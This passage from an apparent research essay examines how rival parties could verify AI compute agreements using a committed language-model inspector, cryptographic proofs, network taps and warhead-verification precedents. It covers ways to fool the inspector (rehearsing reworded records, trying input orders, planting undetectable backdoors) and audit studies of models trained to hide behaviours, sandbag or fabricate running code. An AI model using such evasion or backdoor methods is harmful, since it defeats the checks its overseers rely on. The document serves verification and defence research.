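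A also has a copy of the inspector and knows the rule, so given enough time, it could keep rewriting a suspicious document and running the inspector on it until the document passed. Hourly commitments leave A much less time, although a language model can rewrite a message in seconds. B could also choose the prompt from several agreed wordings after A has committed, but if A knows all the wordings, it can test its documents against each one.

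B is better protected if it can recheck old records with a new inspector, an idea from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a cheater would have to anticipate which tricks future software would miss. A and B could agree that B may inspect any stored record again within five years, using a better model, and A would have to keep its records for that long.

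B should also choose committed records at random and compare them with outside evidence, such as a supplier's invoice or another company's copy of a message. Cankaya calculates that 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record if 1% of the records are false, and that 3,000 checks have the same chance if 0.1% are false. Both figures assume that a check always recognises a false record. Random checks also give little protection against a single forged project plan.

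### Counting the runs

An inspector that always picks the highest-scoring token returns the same verdict on the same input, so A gains nothing by running it again. But A could vary the input. Suppose A may choose the order of the messages in a window, and each order has an independent 10% chance of getting an incriminating message past the inspector. After trying 30 orders, A would have a 96% chance of having found one that works. This is another reason to agree in advance on the order of the records and where each window begins and ends.

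A might also claim that a run crashed and ask for another. B should give each run a number before it starts and accept at most one verdict per number. A must account for every number, and the agreement should limit restarts.

If B does not know which hidden record a proof covers, it needs another way to detect when A uses the same record twice. A can commit once to a secret key *k* and publish with each proof the tag H(*k*, *i*), where *i* is the record's position in the chain. The proof shows that A computed the tag correctly. The same record always produces the same tag, so B can reject repeats, but B cannot tell which record a tag belongs to without *k*. Some cryptocurrencies use such tags to stop people from spending a hidden coin twice.

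No counter can stop A from running its own copy of the inspector on draft records before they enter the chain. B's only real protection is to rely as much as possible on devices whose readings A cannot edit.

### The precedent of nuclear warheads

Arms-control researchers have faced a similar problem for decades. Under a disarmament treaty, an inspector may need to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead, but its owner cannot reveal the design. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a physical zero-knowledge proof.

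The inspector sends neutrons through the object, and detectors on the far side count how many pass at each point. Before the test, the owner secretly *preloads* each detector with a number of counts. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through at a certain point. The owner preloads 700 there to bring the total to 1,000, and chooses the preload at every other point to reach the same total. A genuine warhead then gives about 1,000 everywhere, and the inspector never learns the 300. A fake that lets 420 through gives 1,120, well outside the usual random variation of about 32.

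The owner could cheat by preloading 580 for the fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly picks which to use on the suspect object and which on a reference warhead. If the set with 580 goes to the reference warhead, the total is only 880. The owner has a 1 in 2 chance of escaping detection in one test, but only a 1 in 32 chance over five.

The protocol shows only that two objects match, so the reference warhead has to be genuine. If the owner supplied a fake as the reference and an identical fake for dismantlement, every test would pass. The usual solution is for inspectors to choose the reference themselves, for example from a missile on active duty during a surprise visit, because a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes.

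A and B have no exact equivalent of this reference warhead, since no two companies' records are alike. But B's engineers can copy the surprise visit by taking evidence from a running machine picked at random, where A would have had to keep up any deception all the time.

Earlier systems protected the design with an *information barrier*, a device that measures the warhead and displays only a pass or a fail. Cankaya's two examples are CIVET, which analyses radiation data on simple hardware with software that both sides developed, and TRIS, which uses custom circuits to examine a compressed radiation spectrum. An inspector model on a jointly guarded machine would play much the same role. But according to Cankaya, after three decades of work, extremely simple chips are the only electronics that rival states both trust.

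### Logging the traffic of AI chips

Cankaya's system, which exists only as a working draft, takes its evidence from the network cables instead of from documents. It is for rival states, and the parties correspond to A and B as follows:

1. A group of AI chips, perhaps a few hundred, can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables. Simple devices called *network taps* copy and hash all the traffic on those cables.

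2. The hashes travel through an optical fibre that splits in two, so A and B receive the same signal. A recomputes the hashes to make sure that the tap has sent nothing else.

3. A stores the traffic itself and keeps a list of what each part contains.

4. Later, B picks some hashes at random. A must put the matching data into a closed evaluation room inside its own data centre.

5. Three sets of computers, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party, repeat the computation and check it against the rules. A result leaves the room only if all three agree.

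If A cannot supply the data, or the data do not match the hash, A fails the check. If the repeated computation gives a different output, the two sides investigate, because a technical fault could be the cause. Cankaya would replace the evaluation room with zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical enough.

This design improves on signed documents because the taps hash the traffic as it passes, before A can edit it. It also covers all traffic on the monitored cables, including anything A would not have recorded. An inspector model could read the captured prompts and replies, but not conversations that engineers have in person.

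The system works only if A has no other way to get data in or out. Radio signals and power lines can carry data past the taps, and Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep these channels below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. Engineers have not yet built the hardwired filter that would remove hidden signals from network traffic. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

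According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anjay Friedman of the research organisation RAND led a discussion on how to log models' inputs and outputs securely and completely, so that inspectors can later sample and recompute them.

### Work that leaves no record

Some proposed agreements would let companies use their chips to run existing models but not to train stronger ones. 孙 reports that Anthropic suggests regulators could ask a company for proofs of the inference it did over a certain period. These proofs would show that the inference took place, but they could not rule out that the company was training other models at the same time. A could prove every answer from the chips in one building while training Heron on the chips in another.

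For this reason, Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, pairs proofs and repeated computation with measures that account for undeclared computing. One measure is to fill a machine's memory with random data and ask for randomly chosen pieces at short notice. If the data take up all the memory, there is no room for a second model. An operator could cheat by keeping the data on another server, but fetching them would take longer. Cankaya gives about 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds for reading local memory and 1 to 2 microseconds for a request to another server. Filling the working memory of a whole group of chips would take tens of minutes, so the test suits occasional checks better than constant monitoring. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a test over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

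Power meters provide a rougher check. At the AViD workshop, Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp presented early work on recognising broad types of computation from a chip's power use. Training often draws power in a different pattern from answering questions, so B might notice a large training run without seeing any data.

All of these measures need access to the machines, which B cannot have at a site it does not know about. To find hidden sites, B would have to compare the number of chips A has bought with the number at the declared sites, and look for unexplained electricity use. If 20,000 of A's chips are missing from the declared sites, even perfect proofs about the rest should not reassure B.

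### What the verdicts reveal

A verdict with two possible values gives B at most one bit of information on average, and usually less. If B already thinks A is 95% likely to comply, the expected information is about 0.29 bits. If the inspector can also return no verdict, the maximum rises to about 1.6 bits. Separate verdicts for each of 977 windows could reveal up to 977 bits, so A would combine the verdicts into one.

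B can learn a lot from a few questions if it can choose each one after seeing the last answer. Suppose the inspector flags one document among the 977 windows. If B may ask about any group of windows, it can ask about half of them, then half of those that remain possible, and find the document's window in ten questions. B could do the same with the size limit in the prompt. Ten questions with different limits would place the size of A's largest permitted model in one of 1,024 parts of the possible range, even though the agreement entitles B to know only that the size is below the limit.

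*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) addresses this with a design for a language-model inspector that runs inside protected hardware. The inspector reads one party's private files and answers another party's questions with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A filter blocks any other output, and the inspector counts the questions. Each answer is one of four options and so reveals at most two bits, which limits a session of 40 questions to 80 bits.

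Rowstron notes that *L* yes-or-no questions would reveal a secret of *L* bits, and argues that the limit puts a 256-bit key out of reach. This holds for a single session, but with 40 yes-or-no answers per session, B would have the whole key after seven sessions, so the limit has to cover the life of the agreement. The number of bits revealed also does not measure the harm. Nine yes-or-no answers are enough to identify which day of the year a product will launch, and a single answer could reveal whether A has abandoned a line of research.

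The signed specification already fixes the prompt and the size limit written in it. A and B should also fix the set of records and allow only one combined verdict per quarter. With two possible outcomes, this reveals at most four bits a year. Each deliberate fault can also leak a bit, so Cankaya would have the two sides agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating.

After a verdict of "violation", B will want to know which document caused it, and any answer will reveal far more than the verdict did. The agreement should settle in advance who may read that document. For example, A could show the flagged window to a referee both sides chose, and B would learn only whether the referee agreed with the inspector.

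## Judging whether the committed model can be trusted

Even if A's records are genuine and complete, B still depends on the inspector's judgement. The proof shows that *y* = *V*(*D*(*F*, *W*, *T*(*p*, *x*))) for the weights *W* that *C*₁ fixes. The agreed rule appears in this equation only as text in the prompt *p*, and whether the equation holds does not depend on whether the records *x* break that rule. A biased, incompetent or secretly altered model therefore satisfies the equation as well as a good one.

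### Opposite verdicts with valid proofs

Suppose a tiny inspector reads two numbers from a job log: the size of the training run, in tenths of the permitted size, and how often the word "test" appears. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, subtracts 10 and returns "violation" if the total is above 0. Heron is a training run of twice the permitted size, and its log contains "test" three times, so the inspector reads 20 and 3.

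| Inspector | Weight for size | Weight for "test" | Total for Heron's log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 20 + 0 − 10 = 10 | Violation |
| Second | 1 | −5 | 20 − 15 − 10 = −5 | No violation |

A could commit to either inspector and make a valid proof of its verdict. If A committed to the first and reported "no violation", B's program would reject the proof because the first inspector's weights do not produce that verdict. If A committed to the second instead, the program would accept the same false verdict.

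The two inspectors give the same verdict on every log that does not contain the word "test", so B could try thousands of such logs without noticing a difference. B could read the weights in this example, since there are only two, and ask why one is −5. A real inspector has billions of weights, and a flaw may involve many of them together.

### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

A *backdoor* is a hidden flaw that lets whoever planted it control a model's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on sample applications, but the sample will probably miss rare inputs on which the model misbehaves. The company could charge applicants for advice on which digits of the requested amount to change to get the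 loan approved.

Either rival could gain from a backdoor in the inspector. A could word a job log to trigger the backdoor and pass inspection. B cannot edit A's records, but it could plant a backdoor that makes the inspector return "violation" whenever those records mention a certain unannounced product. B could then learn from the verdict whether the product exists.

In the theorem, the dishonest trainer produces an altered model and a secret key. With the key, the trainer can change any input slightly so that the model gives whatever output the trainer wants. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved separate results for detectors that can only query the model and for detectors that can also read its weights.

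| | Detector can only question the model | Detector can also read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two types of network with one hidden layer and random, fixed weights in the first layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard (first type), or sparse PCA is hard (second type) |
| What is infeasible without the key | Finding even one input on which the altered and original models differ | Telling the altered network from an honest one, even with the training data |

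A *one-way function* is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography relies on such functions, so the first assumption is mild. Lattice problems are geometric puzzles that newer encryption methods rely on to resist quantum computers. Sparse PCA is the problem of finding a weak pattern in noisy data when the pattern involves only a few of the many variables.

An inspector with two possible verdicts is a classifier, so the first result applies to it. If its trainer was dishonest, B cannot rule out a backdoor by asking it questions, no matter how many B asks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives two reasons why the second result does not cover a large language model. The proof compares the altered weights with a known random distribution, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of a trained model's weights. The proof also does not address the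 difficulty of carrying a hidden signal through many layers.

The theorem does not show that backdoors are common, or that the key is the only way to fool a model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that, for one of the 2022 backdoors, someone without the key can find stronger misleading inputs than the key provides.

Bogdanov and colleagues later extended the theorem to networks with many layers, under three conditions. The first layer must be random, fixed and narrower than the input. The later layers may stretch or shrink differences only within limits, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range. Under these conditions, even a detector with unlimited computing power could hardly do better than guess. The key in this version instead lets its holder take any input and find a very different one with almost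 the same output. Language models normally train their first layer, so this version does not cover them either.

Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a 2024 result by other researchers that does apply to language models. It relies on program obfuscation that is far too slow for practical use, and even the honest models have to contain obfuscated circuits. Two papers from May 2026 deal with already-trained image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* gives a mathematical argument based on sparse PCA, while *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* reports experiments with several defences. Researchers have been extending these results for four years, so A and B should not assume that practical language models will remain unaffected.

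### Removing a flaw without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a user might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, and compares this to washing your hands without first looking for germs. In its main example, which is similar to the inspector, a tax authority buys a model that picks out suspicious returns. The seller has built the model so that a small change to the taxpayer's address, such as "E 64th St." for "East 64th Street", makes a fraudulent return pass.

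The defence builds on an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 101, and a saboteur has made it give a wrong answer for 37 + 25. The user picks a random number, say 40, and asks for 37 + 40 and 25 − 40 instead. The program returns 77 and 86. The user then asks for 77 + 86 and gets 62, the correct answer to 37 + 25. The saboteur could not predict these questions. Even if the program is wrong on a random 15% of questions, all three answers will be right about 61% of the time, so the user can repeat the procedure with new random numbers and take the most common answer.

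This works because the answer to one sum follows from the answers to other, random sums. Goldwasser and colleagues proved similar results for cases where the true function is close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. They assume nothing about the suspect model. But no one yet knows how to use verdicts on other, random messages to work out whether an engineer's message reveals a violation, so the method does not yet help with an inspector.

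A more general defence in the 2022 paper adds random noise to the input and averages the model's answers. This defeats a backdoor that relies on changes smaller than the noise, but a trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger ones. A and B could do something similar with text by having the trimming program *R* standardise spelling, abbreviations and layout before the inspector reads a record. This would undo the change to the address, but not a change in how an engineer describes a project.

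### How well audits find planted flaws

Researchers test auditors by planting flaws in models and asking the auditors to find them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta language model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty, and was further trained not to disclose it. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour.

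When the agent could only hold ordinary conversations with the suspect model, at least one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58% with the best tool, in which another model writes many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. Tools that read or altered the suspect model's internal values helped less. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models and made almost no difference on a harder group. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger auditor might do better.

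The UK AI Security Institute ran a contest that also included harmless models, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed in certain tests, and a second team had 160 person-hours to identify the underperformers. The second team classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

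Questioning a model is especially unlikely to reveal a narrow flaw. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits missed a planted loyalty when the auditors didn't know whom the model favoured, and that detection stayed low even when they did.

Some methods try to find backdoors without knowing the *trigger*, the input that activates one. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a practical scanner of this kind. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 20%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

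The scanner looks for triggers in text that the model generates freely, which works less well when the trigger is a meaning rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried free generation on a model whose trigger was an obsession with a fictional series, and only one of 512 samples was related to the series. A backdoor in an inspector could easily depend on meaning, such as any reference to a cancelled project.

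Another approach is to examine how further training changed a model's weights. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged every backdoor in its tests, but at first it also flagged two of six clean models that had learned at a different rate. A correction removed these false alarms. To use such a method, A and B would need to compare the inspector with clean models trained in much the same way.

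### Training the inspector as a test and a remedy

Auditors have a better chance of exposing a flaw if they can train the suspect model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on obvious examples of the suspected behaviour while letting only a small share of the trainable weights change, usually 3% to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form learns to show it openly after fewer changes than a model without it.

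They planted five behaviours, such as leaving out warnings, and made a clean counterpart for each model. Ten questioning methods could not tell the pairs apart, but limited training separated all five. It also worked on an unplanted flaw in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a public model that sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. When 5% of the trainable weights could change, this behaviour reached 64% of its level under full training. Two other behaviours did not appear at all, and an earlier search had found no sign of them in the model.

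Kane and colleagues have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit, and it requires the auditor to suspect the right behaviour or a related one. This is easier for A and B because they know which flaw matters most. They could train the inspector and several similar models to pass obvious violations, and see whether the inspector learns this unusually fast. They should make the trainable copy from the committed integers, in case somebody introduced a flaw during the conversion to integers.

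Training can also repair a model. In the UK contest, training on one correct example from the relevant test brought both underperforming models up to full performance, while training on other tasks did not work. Some harmless models also improved, so improvement was poor evidence of a flaw, but A and B don't need to detect a flaw. They could train any inspector on correctly judged records that resemble A's, test the result and commit to it. This precaution is sensible but gives no guarantee, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a dishonest trainer can make some backdoors survive further training.

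### Proving a test score

If B does not have the inspector's weights, A can prove how the committed model performs on a set of test records. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) presented the first complete demonstration of this for arbitrary types of model. The prover makes a proof for each test record, then either publishes them all or adds another proof that reveals only the score. A customer can later demand a proof that a particular answer came from the same weights.

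| Model | Test data | Parameters | Time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,600 | 0.3 s |
| Small image network | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19,800 | 3.1 s |
| Image generator, second half only | Faces (CelebA) | 1,065,000 | 142 s |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | Programming problems (HumanEval) | 250,000 | 2,781 s |

MNIST has 10,000 test images, so proving the small image network's score on all of them would take almost nine hours. For nanoGPT, each token needed its own proof, so a program of 100 tokens would take 77 hours. The prover also needed a 219 GB key file. Proving has since become much faster, and FlashProve could prove one-word verdicts on 1,000 test records, each filling one window, in about 2.6 hours.

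*zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, improves the order of the steps. The auditor names the measure, the trainer commits to the weights, and then the auditor chooses the test texts, so the trainer cannot adjust the weights to suit them. The measure can be a safety score, or a fairness score that compares the model's errors on two groups of texts. To check that an inspector does not treat one company more leniently, the two groups could be records in A's usual style and records in B's.

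For a text of 512 tokens, *zkLLMPoT* reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These figures are sums of separate measurements on artificial numbers, not times for complete proofs about real models.

Robustness is harder to prove than a score, because the claim covers every small change to an input, not just a list of examples. By the 2022 theorem, no efficient test of a finished model can certify that it is robust, at least for the types of network the theorem covers, because a model that can be misled by a small change to any input can look exactly like one that can't. Designers can instead limit how much each layer magnifies a change, and a prover could in principle show that the weights respect those limits. But for an inspector, it is hard to say which changes should not affect the verdict, since even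 a tiny edit, such as adding "not" to "we started Heron", may be one that should.

A could also prove that a particular backdoor scanner found nothing in secret weights, but this would not rule out backdoors that the scanner misses. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) showed that when the weights are secret, a valid proof also does not establish the model's effective size or how much computation went into its output.

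### Why a score covers only the test

A very high score can be worthless if the auditor chooses the wrong measure. If 1% of the test records contain a violation, an inspector that always outputs "no violation" is right 99% of the time, and A could prove this score honestly. B should therefore ask for the share of violations the inspector misses, reported separately from its false alarms.

If the inspector catches all 1,000 violations in a test, B can be 95% confident that the inspector misses no more than about 0.3% of violations of the same kind. This inference requires A's real records to resemble a random draw from the same source as the test records. But A writes its own records, and if it wants to hide a violation, it will look for wording that the test did not include.

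Testing is even less likely to find a planted flaw. Suppose the inspector passes any log whose job name contains one particular code of 12 letters and digits. There are about 5 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, so even if B tested a billion logs, each with a different random code, the chance of including the right one would be only about 1 in 5 billion. Choosing the tests after A commits to the weights does not help, because the flaw does not depend on which tests B chooses.

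South and colleagues acknowledge that a proof of an evaluation is only as useful as the evaluation. *zkLLMPoT* likewise warns against treating a certificate as a broader guarantee that a model is safe or fit for a particular use.

### Public or secret weights

If both sides hold the weights, B does not need A's proofs of test scores, because it can run any test itself. It can also train copies of the inspector and invite outside experts to do the same. The experiments suggest that being able to train copies is the main benefit of having the weights, since the tools in *AuditBench* that only examined the models' internals added little.

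The disadvantage is that A can test reworded documents on its own copy of the inspector before committing to them. Keeping the weights secret from A would prevent this, but A needs them to run the inspector.

B could keep the weights secret for a while by publishing a hiding commitment to them and handing them over only after A has committed to its records, so that A has no chance to rehearse. However, A would have to let a rival's model that it had never studied judge its private records. A would also have little time to find any flaw B had planted to reveal secrets or produce false accusations. The arrangement works only once per inspector, because A could rehearse with the same weights before the next inspection.

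Keeping the weights from B would be worse, because B could then look for a planted flaw only through questions and proven scores.

Shared weights are therefore the better choice, although they make rehearsal easier. Device readings and later rechecks with a new inspector can limit the harm from rehearsal.

### What the commitment adds

A and B can gather evidence about the inspector through methods such as audits, joint acceptance tests, proofs of how it was trained and comparisons within a panel of inspectors. Without the commitment, this evidence would be useless, because A could run a different model during the actual inspection. Once both sides accept the test results for a set of weights, B knows that those exact weights produced the later verdicts.

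Small changes matter because even brief retraining can add or remove a hidden behaviour. *AViD Workshop 2026* similarly notes that an evaluation of a commercial model may no longer be valid once the developer has modified the model. The signed specification keeps the rest of the inspector's set-up the same as in the tests.

The evidence can also grow over time. If a supplier's invoice later shows that the inspector missed a violation, both sides know which weights produced the wrong verdict and which other verdicts came from the same weights. They can then correct the inspector, test and commit to the new version, and run it on the stored records.

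### More authority than the proof has earned

This precision could make people trust the verdict too much. A minister or company director who hears that A has a "mathematical proof" of "no violation" may conclude that A has complied. Similar misunderstandings have already arisen about commercial proofs. Gong and colleagues cite descriptions by Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency devices, and CoinGecko, a market-data provider, that wrongly imply a proof of inference confirms a model's size.

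Suppose B initially thinks there is a 10% chance that A has broken the rule. Suppose also that the records are genuine, and that the inspector misses 20% of violations and raises a false alarm on 1% of innocent records. After a verdict of "no violation", the chance that A has broken the rule is still about 2.2%. The proof's own chance of error is already negligible, so reducing it further would not lower this figure. If the inspector missed every violation, the chance would stay at about 10%, however good the proof was.

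A proof might lead B to cut back on site visits and other checks that could expose a bad inspector, whereas without one B would at least know that it was relying on A's word. The agreement should therefore require every verdict to include the inspector's measured error rates, for example, "No violation found, by an inspector that missed 20% of the violations in joint tests."
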